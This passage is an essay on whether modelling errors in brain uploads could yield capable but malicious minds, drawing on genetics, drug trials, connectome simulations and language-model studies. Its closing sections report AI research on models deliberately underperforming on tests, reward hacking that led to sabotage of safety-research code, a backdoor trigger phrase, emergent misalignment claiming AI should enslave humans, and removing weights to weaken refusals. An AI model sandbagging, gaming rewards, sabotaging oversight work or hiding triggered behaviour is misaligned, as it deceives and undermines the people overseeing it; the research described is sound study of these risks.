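A mutation resembles one kind of upload error more closely than a wound does, because it changes the same part in every cell that uses it. The best-known example comes from a Dutch family that the geneticist Han Brunner and his collaborators described in 1993. According to *Investigation of Electrostatic Effects on Enyzme Catalysis*, each of the five affected men had a single-letter change in a gene called MAOA. The change puts a stop signal partway through the instructions for monoamine oxidase A, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, noradrenaline and related chemicals in the brain. The gene is on the X chromosome, and men have only one X, so they have no spare copy.

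The men had borderline intellectual disability, and the family's recorded behaviour included impulsive aggression, arson, attempted rape and exhibitionism. The case suggests that small errors can do serious harm, since one wrong letter seems to have contributed to very serious crimes. It is weaker evidence that such errors could produce competent malice, because the aggression was impulsive and the men's intelligence was also impaired. The five men were also from one family, so other things they shared may have contributed.

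Later cases of what doctors now call Brunner syndrome are similarly mixed. *Genotype-Driven Diagnosis Enables Targeted Pharmacological Treatment in Brunner Syndrome*, a case report and review from July 2026, describes the syndrome as impulsive aggression with a varying degree of intellectual disability. It also reports that mice without the gene are unusually aggressive, which makes it more likely that the gene, and not just the family, was responsible. Falcão, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *BRUNNER SYNDROME*, describe a man in Lisbon who injured himself and had thoughts of suicide and of killing people. He had also been short of oxygen at birth, so it is hard to tell which of his problems came from the gene. Cesari, Ochandiano and colleagues (2023), in *Outpatient management of REM sleep behavior disorder case in Brunner syndrome*, describe a 46-year-old man in Barcelona with mild intellectual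 disability and psychotic symptoms, who went to the clinic because he shouted and acted out his dreams while asleep.

Very few people have a disabled MAOA gene, but everyone has a repeated stretch of DNA in front of it. *Emotional stability is associated with the MAOA promoter uVNTR polymorphism in women* reports that people have two to five copies of this stretch, and that versions with three and a half or four copies produce more of the MAOA enzyme. Journalists called the less active version the "warrior gene", and *From warrior genes to translational solutions* traces the research interest to the Dutch family.

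The nickname "warrior gene" greatly exaggerates the effect of MAOA. Studies of a single candidate gene in a few hundred people have often failed to replicate in larger samples, and genome-wide searches have not found any common variant with a large effect on antisocial behaviour. A gene's effect can also depend on circumstances, as in a follow-up of the Vietnam veterans. Kessler Foundation's *Study Finds Link Between Brain Injury and Aggression* (2011) reports that both the location of the injury and the MAOA gene were related to aggression. According to Live Science's *Brain Injury Location Tied to Higher Risk of Aggression*, the gene was linked to aggression in men with wounds outside the prefrontal cortex.

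### Why new mutations more often cause disability

Common variants tend to have small effects because natural selection has had many generations to remove the harmful ones. A new mutation, which neither parent carries, hasn't been through that selection and can be devastating. Geneticists regularly find new mutations in the DNA of children with severe developmental disabilities. They have not identified a comparable set of new mutations that turn a child of ordinary intelligence into a cruel adult.

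This is probably largely because genes don't correspond neatly to traits. Many genes active in the brain do general work, such as building synapses or moving chemicals across membranes, and sympathy, speech, memory and walking all rely on it. A mutation that badly damages such a gene is likely to disrupt all of them. To make someone cruel but otherwise normal, a mutation would have to damage a gene that only concern for others depends on, and nobody has found one.

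Some of the pattern may come from where geneticists look. Parents take a child who can't speak at four to a specialist, who may order a genetic test. A clever man who cheats his business partners is unlikely to be given one. If a rare mutation made people callous without impairing them, it could easily go unnoticed.

On the whole, this evidence supports the claim that errors in the brain's basic machinery mostly impair people's abilities. But a child born with a mutation has to learn to talk, plan and get along with people using a faulty brain, whereas an upload would start with everything the original person had learned. So the same fault might leave an upload far more capable than it leaves a child.

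### How common psychopathy is

Some people with no known injury or disease have little concern for others but can still hold a job, charm an interviewer and carry out a plan. Psychologists call the extreme form of this psychopathy. A working human brain can therefore combine indifference to others with competence, so an upload error that led to this combination would produce something biologically possible.

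*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples with a total of 11,497 adults and found a prevalence of 4.5 percent. The figure was 1.2 percent when psychopathy was measured with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the standard instrument. An assessor interviews the person, reads their files and gives a score from 0 to 40, with 30 as the usual threshold. Several items concern criminal history, so a cold but law-abiding person may score below the threshold. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, because most evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree.

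By the stricter figure, exact uploads of 1,000 randomly chosen adults would include about 12 psychopaths. The number might be higher if the adults were executives, since Sanz-García and colleagues found higher rates in samples from companies and other organisations than among students or the general public.

Twin studies generally attribute about half of the variation in psychopathic traits to genetic differences between people. This figure describes differences among the people studied, not how much of any one psychopath's character is inherited, and it would be higher or lower in a population with different upbringings. No common variant has a large effect, so the inherited part presumably comes from many small genetic differences that happen to push in the same direction. Independent errors in a scan would very rarely all push in that direction, but a single mistake in the functional model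 could more easily have that combined effect.

### From 1,000 patients to 10,000 uploads

Relative risks can make brain injury sound more dangerous than it is. In the Swedish sibling comparison, about 86 of every 1,000 injured people were later convicted of violence, compared with 42 of every 1,000 siblings. The odds doubled, but 914 of every 1,000 injured people had no such conviction. About half of the 86 would presumably have offended anyway, so the injury might account for the violence of the other 44, or 4.4 percent of the injured people.

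Suppose, purely as an illustration, that damage to an upload also has a 4.4 percent chance of making it violent. If a project scans 10,000 peaceful people and damages each upload independently, it should expect about 440 violent uploads and is very unlikely to get fewer than 350. Another project scans one peaceful person, damages the upload once and makes 10,000 copies. Its average is also 440, but it has a 95.6 percent chance of getting no violent uploads and a 4.4 percent chance of getting 10,000.

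If one violent upload is enough for a catastrophe, the first project, where damage is independent, is much more dangerous. The chance that at least one of its n uploads is violent is 1 − 0.956ⁿ, which is already about 99 percent for 100 uploads, while the copying project's risk stays at 4.4 percent however many copies it makes. If the uploads can restrain one another, the copying project is more dangerous. The first project would have about 9,560 peaceful uploads to restrain 440 violent ones, but if the copied upload turned out violent, there would be no peaceful copies to stop it. A mistake in a shared functional model would make the first project's risk more like the copying project's.

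The all-or-nothing result applies to the copies' dispositions, and the copies wouldn't all act on them at once. A man with a damaged frontal lobe may go forty years without hitting anyone because nobody insults him at the wrong moment. Ten thousand copies of him would meet far more insults. If each copy had a one in a thousand chance of a violent outburst in any year, there would be about ten outbursts a year, even though the original man might never have been violent in his life.

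## What drugs, hormones and brain stimulation change in controlled trials

A drug resembles an error in an upload more closely than a mutation does, because it can act on a brain that has already developed. Many drugs also act on one kind of signalling wherever it occurs in the brain, without changing the wiring. If modellers made one type of receptor 20 percent too sensitive in every neuron that has it, the upload would be much like a person who had taken a drug with that effect.

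Researchers can also randomly assign people to take a drug or a placebo. This avoids a problem with studies of head injuries, which is that reckless people are more likely to injure their heads in the first place.

The 2026 assessment that compared slightly wrong update rules to long-term drug use also cited benzodiazepines, sedatives that impair memory formation. Most randomised trials last only hours or weeks, so they are better evidence about errors in forward dynamics than about errors in update rules. Evidence on years of exposure comes mainly from patients.

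### The price of a stranger's pain

In 2010 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her collaborators gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin between neurons. They compared it with a placebo and another drug, according to the abstract that Bownds (2010) quotes. People on citalopram were more likely to call harmful acts, such as killing an innocent person to save five others, forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

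Lowering serotonin had the opposite effect in the game. *Retaliation for unfairness* (Bownds, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which Crockett's group temporarily reduced serotonin in 20 volunteers. The volunteers rejected more offers of 20 or 30 percent of the money, although their mood and their opinion of what was fair stayed the same. According to NEJM Clinician, they didn't know that the greedy proposer was a computer. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to punish a stranger. The wish to harm is very small and provoked, but lowering one chemical made people act on it more often.

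Answers to imaginary dilemmas are weaker evidence of how a drug would change behavior. *Normal Human Variation*, a paper on the ethics of enhancement, warns against concluding from such answers that citalopram would stop a passenger from tackling a hijacker, because the dilemmas involved harm to innocent people and often had no agreed answer.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) had each volunteer make 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The volunteer always got the money, but in half the choices an anonymous stranger got the shocks. The computer carried out one choice at the end, with real money and real shocks. In one experiment, 43 people took 30 mg of citalopram and 46 took a placebo. In the other, 43 took 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine, and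 43 took a placebo.

Leaving out an adjustment for losses, the researchers modelled the value of switching to an option with Δm more money and Δs more shocks as:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

The number κ measures aversion to harm. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with κ close to 1 would give up a lot of money to prevent a single shock. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. On placebo, most people had a higher κ for the stranger's pain.

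Citalopram raised the price at which people would shock a stranger from 44p to 73p a shock, and the price for shocking themselves from 35p to 60p. Over the whole task, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger than people on placebo did. Levodopa didn't significantly change people's aversion to harming either the stranger or themselves, but it reduced the difference between the two, and people on it chose about ten more shocks for the stranger.

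These look like changes in what people valued. Volunteers had to press a key to increase the shocks in half the choices and to reduce them in the other half. The effects weren't limited to choices where harming someone required a key press, as they should have been if the drugs had only made people quicker or slower to act. Neither drug changed pain thresholds, and changes in mood didn't explain the results.

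The levodopa result is more worrying for uploads, because it suggests that a general chemical change can reduce the extra concern people show for others. But people on levodopa still took a stranger's pain about as seriously as their own, which is far from indifference. The evidence is also fairly weak, because the effect only just reached statistical significance and the difference between the two drugs in this respect was not significant.

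### Testosterone in 50 men and in 1,000

Pope, Kouri and Hudson (2000), in *Effects of supraphysiologic doses of testosterone on mood and aggression*, gave 56 men six weeks of testosterone injections and six weeks of placebo, with a six-week gap between them. The dose rose to 600 mg a week, which more than quadrupled the testosterone in the men's blood.

Of the 50 men who reached the full dose of testosterone, 42 showed hardly any psychiatric effect. Six became mildly hypomanic (unusually energetic, elated or irritable), and two markedly so. The average score on a mania scale rose by 2.6 points, but few of the men changed much, as Barber (2000) notes in *Testosterone-Induced Alterations in Mood and Aggression*. Nothing the researchers measured beforehand distinguished the eight hypomanic men from the other 42.

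The men also retaliated more in a computer game when an unseen opponent seemed to take points from them, but diaries kept by their partners or close friends showed no significant change. Fourteen men reported a moderate or sharp rise in manic symptoms. Science News' *Testosterone shows hurtful, helpful sides* reports that these men were not markedly more aggressive than the rest in either the diaries or the game.

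Other trials found smaller effects. *The effects of supraphysiologic doses of testosterone on muscle size and strength* (1996) reports no change in mood or behaviour among 43 men who received 600 mg of testosterone or a placebo every week for ten weeks. In another trial, nearly everyone was unaffected. However, one man on 500 mg a week dropped out after a brief episode resembling an agitated, irritable mania, so an analysis of only the men who finished would have excluded him.

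Chegeni, Pallesen and colleagues (2021), in *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, pooled 12 trials with 562 men. After they excluded one trial as an outlier, testosterone and related steroids raised self-reported aggression by 0.17 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average treated man would report more aggression than about 57 percent of untreated men. In the excluded trial, men on placebo reported more anger than men on testosterone, perhaps because they expected to feel angry. With that trial included, the effect falls to 0.08 standard deviations and could easily be zero. Observers' reports showed no clear effect. Geniole, Bird and colleagues (2020) also pooled experiments and found no significant effect of testosterone on aggression.

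Testosterone may still make some men more aggressive. *Exogenous Testosterone Rapidly Increases Aggressive Behavior in Dominant and Impulsive Men* reports no overall effect, but an increase in aggression among men who scored high on dominance or low on self-control. In *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018) tested 103 men and found that testosterone made them react more strongly to provocation.

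Small trials of this kind have replicated poorly. Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave testosterone gel to 500 men and a placebo to another 500, then measured generosity, trust, competitiveness, risk-taking and willingness to reject unfair offers. They tested nine hypotheses, mostly based on earlier positive findings, and confirmed none. The earlier studies that found effects had 24 to 118 participants. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?*, which appears to report on the same 1,000 men, found no significant effect on whether people stop to think before answering.

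One dose of the gel raises testosterone by only 60 to 80 percent, so these null results don't rule out the reactions to six weeks of high-dose injections. But they are a good reason to be cautious about Crockett's results, because her groups were about a tenth the size of Dreber's.

If a modelling error affected people as Pope's injections did, about 160 of 1,000 uploads, each of a different man, would be hypomanic. Interviewing the men beforehand might not reveal which ones. Most of the 160 would probably be reckless or irritable, but nothing in these trials suggests that they would plan to harm anyone.

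### Alcohol and prefrontal stimulation

Alcohol has a larger effect on aggression than testosterone does. It acts across much of the brain, strengthening the main inhibitory signal and weakening the main excitatory one. In the usual experiment, a volunteer plays a reaction-time game in which the winner of each round sets the strength of the loser's electric shock. In pooled experiments, drinkers choose shocks roughly half a standard deviation stronger than people on placebo do. The effect depends heavily on whether the drinker is provoked and whether they have a bad temper when sober.

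The comparison is flawed because many people can tell whether they are drunk. But the result is plausible, and it fits the argument that a general fault would usually damage competence along with conduct. For example, a man drunk enough to want a fight is also worse at planning, and he may regret his behavior the next morning.

Stimulating the prefrontal cortex affects one area of the brain, so it resembles a local fault more than a systematic one. In 2006 Daria Knoch and her collaborators in Zurich used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the right prefrontal cortex. Volunteers then accepted more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. They still judged the offers unfair, but that judgment had less influence on what they did, much as with the accountant EVR.

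In 2018 Olivia Choy, Adrian Raine and Roy Hamilton passed a weak current through the prefrontal cortex of healthy adults for 20 minutes, to make it more active. Compared with people who had sham stimulation, these volunteers said they would be less likely to commit an assault described in a story, and judged the assault to be more wrong. To measure actual aggression, the researchers counted the pins each person stuck into a picture of a doll that stood for someone they knew, and the two groups stuck in just as many. Later experiments with weak currents have had mixed results.

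### Gambling, spending and sex on dopamine agonists

Some patients spend years taking a drug that alters one kind of signalling. Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine, so doctors can prescribe levodopa to replace the dopamine or a dopamine agonist, which imitates dopamine at its receptors. Agonists act on the circuits for reward as well as movement, and some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

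Daniel Weintraub and his collaborators studied 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* reports that they picked patients at random from scheduled clinic visits and interviewed them, with support from a manufacturer. MDedge gives these rates:

| Current disorder | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
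| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

Everyone in the study, including the patients in the right-hand column, had taken some drug for Parkinson's for at least a year, usually levodopa. If the agonists caused the whole difference, about one in ten patients taking them had a disorder that they wouldn't otherwise have had at the time.

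Impulse control disorders affect more patients over several years. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* (Corvol, 2018) reports that about 46 percent of patients developed one within five years; most of the group had taken dopamine agonists. The study followed 411 patients, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s patients may be higher than thought*. The disorders were about four times as common in patients who had ever taken an agonist, and the risk rose with both dose and length of treatment. Levodopa was not strongly linked to the disorders.

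These patients were not randomly assigned to take agonists, and doctors may prescribe the drugs to people who were already more likely to gamble. But the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, also found that most of these behaviours were less common in people who had stopped taking the drugs than in people still taking them. Together with the effect of dose, this makes it very likely that the agonists were a cause.

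*Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, a German guideline, defines an impulse control disorder as a failure to resist an impulse, temptation or drive to do something harmful to oneself or others. The change may go beyond the disinhibition this definition suggests. Suppose a fault in Marta's copy caused such a disorder. The copy would remember setting aside $20,000 for Ines's nursing course and would still want her to finish. By March it might have lost the money at online roulette, hidden the statements and borrowed from a colleague to win it back.

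Such a copy would have an appetite that Marta never had, and might try to satisfy it with some cunning for months. So a systematic error could give an upload a new aim without making it incompetent. Ines would have no money for her course, even though the copy wouldn't be aiming to hurt her. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, note that these disorders can cause legal, criminal and family problems. However, the typical harm is debt, and exhibitionism and similar behaviour are rare, according to the German guideline.

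### How a drug differs from a wrong update rule

A drug can change what people learn as well as what they do. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning* tested 90 volunteers on a task in which they had to learn when to press a button and when to hold still. People normally have more trouble learning to act to avoid a punishment, or to hold still to earn a reward. Levodopa weakened this bias, and citalopram had different effects.

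A fault in the update rules, h, gradually alters the connections and their strengths, w. Correcting h would prevent further damage, but w would still contain everything the upload had learned in the meantime. The Parkinson's patients' urges faded once their dopamine receptors were back to normal conditions, so an upload with corrected rules might also unlearn some of what it had learned under the faulty ones. It would still remember having gambled, and some habits might remain.

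Correcting an error in an upload would be much harder than stopping a drug, because someone would have to find the error first. A neurologist whose patient has started buying things compulsively can check the prescription, but an upload's engineers might be looking for one wrong number among thousands, and might not realise that the upload had changed. The body also clears a drug within hours or days unless the patient takes more, while a modelling error acts at full strength all the time.

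Living brains often adapt to a drug, for instance by reducing the number of receptors it acts on. An upload would adapt this way only if the modellers had included the process. A mild error in the upload might therefore have a stronger lasting effect than the drug it resembles.

### Doses that no trial would permit

Drug trials show a biased sample of the ways signalling can go wrong. Companies drop compounds with frightening effects early, and ethics committees limit the doses of the rest. A compound that reliably made volunteers cold towards their own children would probably not reach a pharmacy. Researchers also tend to choose volunteers who are likely to cope. Crockett and Pope both excluded people with a history of mental illness.

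Steroid use outside trials can go far beyond what the trials test. Chegeni and colleagues cite a group of users who took an average of 1,278 mg a week, with one taking 7,000 mg, and who had used steroids for about nine years. EHD's *Effects of High Steroid Doses Elicit Psychiatric Symptoms* quotes an official at the American drug abuse institute who estimated that 2 to 10 percent of men develop manic behaviour or similar problems at 500 or 600 mg a week, and expected a higher share at the doses abusers take. Studies of users can't settle what those higher doses do, because many users took other drugs too, and some of the research drew on prisoners and nightclub bouncers.

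Trials are also too small to detect rare disasters. If 50 people take a drug and none becomes cruel, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 500 people and no cases, it could still be 0.6 percent. That risk might be acceptable for a medicine, but not for an upload that could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Trials usually change one thing at a time, but a model of the brain could have many small errors at once. With 30 kinds of receptor, there are 435 possible pairs of errors, even ignoring the size and direction of each error. A modeller could also remove one kind of signalling entirely or reverse its effect, which no doctor would do to a volunteer.

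In a person, the body often limits how long an extreme state can last. Too much serotonin can cause a dangerous fever, and stimulants can stop the heart. An upload has no heart, and its makers could leave fever out of the simulation, so it might stay for months in a state that would kill a person within a day.

Most of the extreme settings would probably cause seizures or stupor, which gives some support to the claim that errors rarely lead to competent malice. The dangerous settings would be those with effects between those of an approved dose and stupor, where an upload could still function but might want very different things. Engineers who found a new upload in a stupor would adjust its parameters until it could do its job, and might leave it in this dangerous range.

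## Experiments on simulated nervous systems and artificial networks

Researchers have adjusted simulated nervous systems until they behave sensibly, though so far only those of small animals. These models show how much of an animal's behaviour researchers can reproduce from measurements and how much requires tuning, but they provide little evidence about values. The closest experiments on conduct use language models, because researchers can damage or retrain one copy and compare it with an unaltered one.

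### Worms, flies and mice

In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the nematode worm *C. elegans*'s about 300 neurons. The most advanced simulation of the worm, BAAIWorm, appeared in 2024. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm senses its surroundings and wriggles in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical.

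Much of BAAIWorm was fitted to data. Its developers checked only five of the simulated neurons against electrical recordings and assigned parameters to the rest according to their function. They then used an optimisation procedure to set the synapses so that the network's activity matched recordings from real worms. The wiring still matters, since removing the simulated synapses impairs forward movement. The model can't learn, whereas real worms learn which smells go with food. It also isn't a copy of any particular worm, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

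In 2023 researchers stimulated neurons in living worms and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act away from synapses.

Researchers now have much better maps of the fly nervous system. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole central nervous system, published in June. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* describes a map of a male fly, released in September, that covers 166,700 neurons. Both maps include the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can connect a simulated brain to simulated legs.

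A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest dense map of its brain covers a cubic millimetre. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that checking the result would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Better software has since made checking far cheaper.

Zanichelli and colleagues list what was still missing in 2025:

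| Animal | Neurons | What models reproduce | Some of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Crawling, steering towards a chemical | Few electrical recordings; no neuropeptides (small protein-like signals); activity forecasts last only seconds |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Eye control, swimming with a moving background | No fully checked wiring map; no substantial data on plasticity |
| Fly | 140,000 in the brain | Feeding, grooming, detecting motion | Receptors mostly unknown; no normal resting activity; brain and body usually simulated separately |
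| Mouse | 70 million | Small pieces of cortex | No whole-brain map, so modellers infer the wiring |

### A fly model with one fitted number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the map of one fly's brain. Each neuron i has a voltage v that leaks back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts, and an input g that fades:

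dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, g_i immediately increases by a constant W times the number of synapses from j to i, or decreases by that amount if j is inhibitory. Neuron i fires when its voltage reaches −45 millivolts. With these values, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses signal to it at once.

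The synapse counts come from the map. Software inferred from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and therefore whether it excites or inhibits other neurons. The electrical constants come from earlier work on flies. Shiu and colleagues fitted only W, which they set to 0.275 millivolts so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart. Each run lasts one simulated second. The connections never change, so the model has forward dynamics but no update rules.

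Researchers tested the model by using light to switch chosen neurons on or off in living flies. In one experiment, they activated 106 types of neuron, one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its mouthpart, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also made the fly extend its mouthpart. The model was right for 95 percent of the types, though predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 percent.

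A prediction about taste is more impressive. Earlier work suggested that one class of taste neurons attracted flies to low salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved that way. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were right, or 84 percent excluding the test of 106 types.

Shiu and colleagues also shuffled the connection strengths at random. The real wiring activated MN9 in every run, but only one of 100 shuffled versions did. The comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they had chosen W to make that wiring produce this response, but it is still good evidence that the map matters.

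Their robustness checks are the most useful part of the study for judging damaged uploads. Changing W by 30 percent in either direction reduced accuracy from 91 percent to between 85 and 88 percent. Making inhibition 50 percent stronger or weaker reduced accuracy by only two or three points. But about a quarter of the neurons release glutamate, which can excite or inhibit in flies, and in the model it always inhibits. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, although many other predictions stayed the same.

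A moderate error in strength therefore had little effect, while a systematic mistake about one chemical removed a restraint and left much else working. That restraint, a fly's refusal of bitter food, is only a reflex, but a modelling error could remove an upload's restraint in the same way without making it incompetent.

Some of the model's failures have identifiable causes. Its neurons are silent at rest, so inhibiting them has no effect. As a result, the model failed to identify cells that work by releasing others from inhibition. Its prediction about a cell type called Usnea was also wrong. When the researchers blocked a gene needed to process neuropeptides in those cells, the flies fed as if the cells had been silenced, so Usnea probably relies on signals that the model doesn't include.

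### What training puts in the gaps

A human upload would have far more gaps than Shiu's fly. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay opposing emulation research, filling those gaps with machine learning would undermine the case for uploads.

Suppose the builders of Marta's upload can't measure how her synapses change over a day, so they put in a trainable part and adjust it until the upload keeps accounts well. Many possible parts would do the job, but very few of them would work as Marta's synapses do, so training is unlikely to find one that does. Each gap filled this way makes the upload more capable but not much more like Marta. The builders could train the upload to imitate her, but language models already imitate people quite well without working as people do. The essay describes a copy that is just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its inhuman learning rules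 take effect.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a virtual body. Its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring could also be trained to control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A walking virtual fly is therefore poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain.

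The September map prompted many similar demonstrations, including a fly that appeared to play a video game. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) writes that "we have not uploaded flies." He found that most of the demonstrations with published code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, which made the wiring irrelevant.

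The best reply to the essay is that builders could train parts to match biology instead of to perform well. They could keep Marta's wiring exactly as scanned and fit each type of synapse to recordings of real human synapses. They would then be using machine learning to measure rules that people largely share, and what is particular to Marta would still come from her scan.

A model of the fly's visual system by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues suggests that fixed wiring can keep a model close to biology even when it is trained to perform a task. The model has about 45,000 neurons and 734 adjustable parameters. The researchers trained it to detect motion in film clips, without fitting it to neural recordings, and it reproduced which real cells respond to brightening or darkening and which direction of movement they prefer. The result depended heavily on having the correct wiring and correctly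 marking each connection as excitatory or inhibitory.

Networks trained without such detailed wiring do worse at reproducing neural activity. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues trained a network to predict how male flies court, using data from flies in which they had silenced one of 23 types of visual neuron. The network predicted the flies' behaviour, but the correlation between its internal activity and that of real neurons was only about 35 percent.

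The reply is persuasive about how an upload should be built, but the recordings needed to build one that way would be hard to get. One group trained networks on the neural activity of 284 worms and could forecast it about 20 seconds ahead. If the trend in their results holds, forecasting two minutes ahead would take about 8,400 worms. Marta's update rules work over weeks, so fitting them would take far longer recordings.

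Builders could at least run a control like the worm in the fly's body, by trying to train a stranger's scan to pass as Marta. If they succeed, the fact that her own scan passes shows very little.

The essay's wider objection, that AI developers would exploit partial knowledge of the brain, applies even to an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. On its account, solving anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem would do more harm than good. A secret project would probably leak, and a project that tried to copy brains without understanding them would still create tools for copying pieces of them. Leaving out the update rules would keep the most dangerous knowledge out of reach, but an uploaded person who lasted only a minute would be about as useful as a language model.

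The essay concedes that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far and that mapping a brain's wiring alone may be harmless. Its objection also weakens as ordinary AI improves, because developers who already have very capable systems would gain less from a piece of a brain.

### Random changes to language models

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which are roughly comparable to the strengths of synapses. Developers first train the model to continue text, then to be helpful and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers can alter the weights and measure the model's abilities and behavior.

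Developers often round a network's weights to save memory, which adds small errors that are close to random. In 2024 Junyuan Hong and his collaborators tested three models with five compression methods and measured eight aspects of behavior, including toxicity, fairness and privacy. Rounding each weight to one of 16 values left behavior about as good as before. Rounding to eight values or deleting half the weights made it clearly worse.

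Some damage stops a model from working. Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that deleting one particular weight out of billions could make a model produce gibberish, while deleting thousands of other unusually large weights had only a small effect.

Noise can also make a model worse at refusing harmful requests before it badly damages the model's other abilities. In 2025 Prithviraj Singh Shahani and two colleagues added random noise to the signals inside several models. Harmful output rose by up to 27 percent, while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. The weaker refusals resemble disinhibition more than a wish to harm.

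Noise can also disrupt bad behavior. Cameron Tice and his collaborators studied models that had been told to do badly on tests. Adding noise to the weights could raise the models' scores, apparently because it disrupted their deliberate underperformance before it damaged their knowledge.

In both experiments, noise weakened a behaviour that somebody had added to the model's basic abilities. Noise in an upload should disrupt elaborate plots early, because a plot needs many parts to work together, but the results are less reassuring about scruples. Kindness would be just as vulnerable if it were only a superficial addition to self-interest. However, children start learning kindness at about the same time as speech, so it is probably much more deeply embedded than a chatbot's refusals.

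Researchers can weaken a model's refusals by removing selected weights while leaving most of its abilities intact. This damage is targeted rather than random, but it shows that conduct and ability can be partly separate, as they seem to be in some patients with frontal injuries.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their collaborators trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which coding requests were answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, its answers sometimes included malicious advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such views.

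Another model graded the answers. In the first four rows below, an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

| Model | Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | About 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Up to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Insecure code | About 6% |
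| Smaller Qwen2.5 models | Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Up to 40% |

The 20 percent figure comes from eight selected questions. On a broader set that the researchers chose in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. They also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so an interviewer who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

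The last row, from work by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and their collaborators, matters most for the claim about errors. The models that learned to give bad advice behaved much worse after this narrow training but still gave coherent answers 99 percent of the time. The Qwen model that learned to write insecure code was coherent only 67 percent of the time, so one could dismiss it as partly broken.

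In November 2025 Anthropic described a case closer to ordinary training. Its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks that rewarded cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of trials. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. As with the security class, the other misconduct seems to have depended more on what the cheating implied about the model's character than on the cheating itself.

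OpenAI researchers found a likely mechanism in GPT-4o: a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters, which grew stronger when the model was trained on bad advice. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Betley's group later trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, apparently because the narrow training had selected a whole character.

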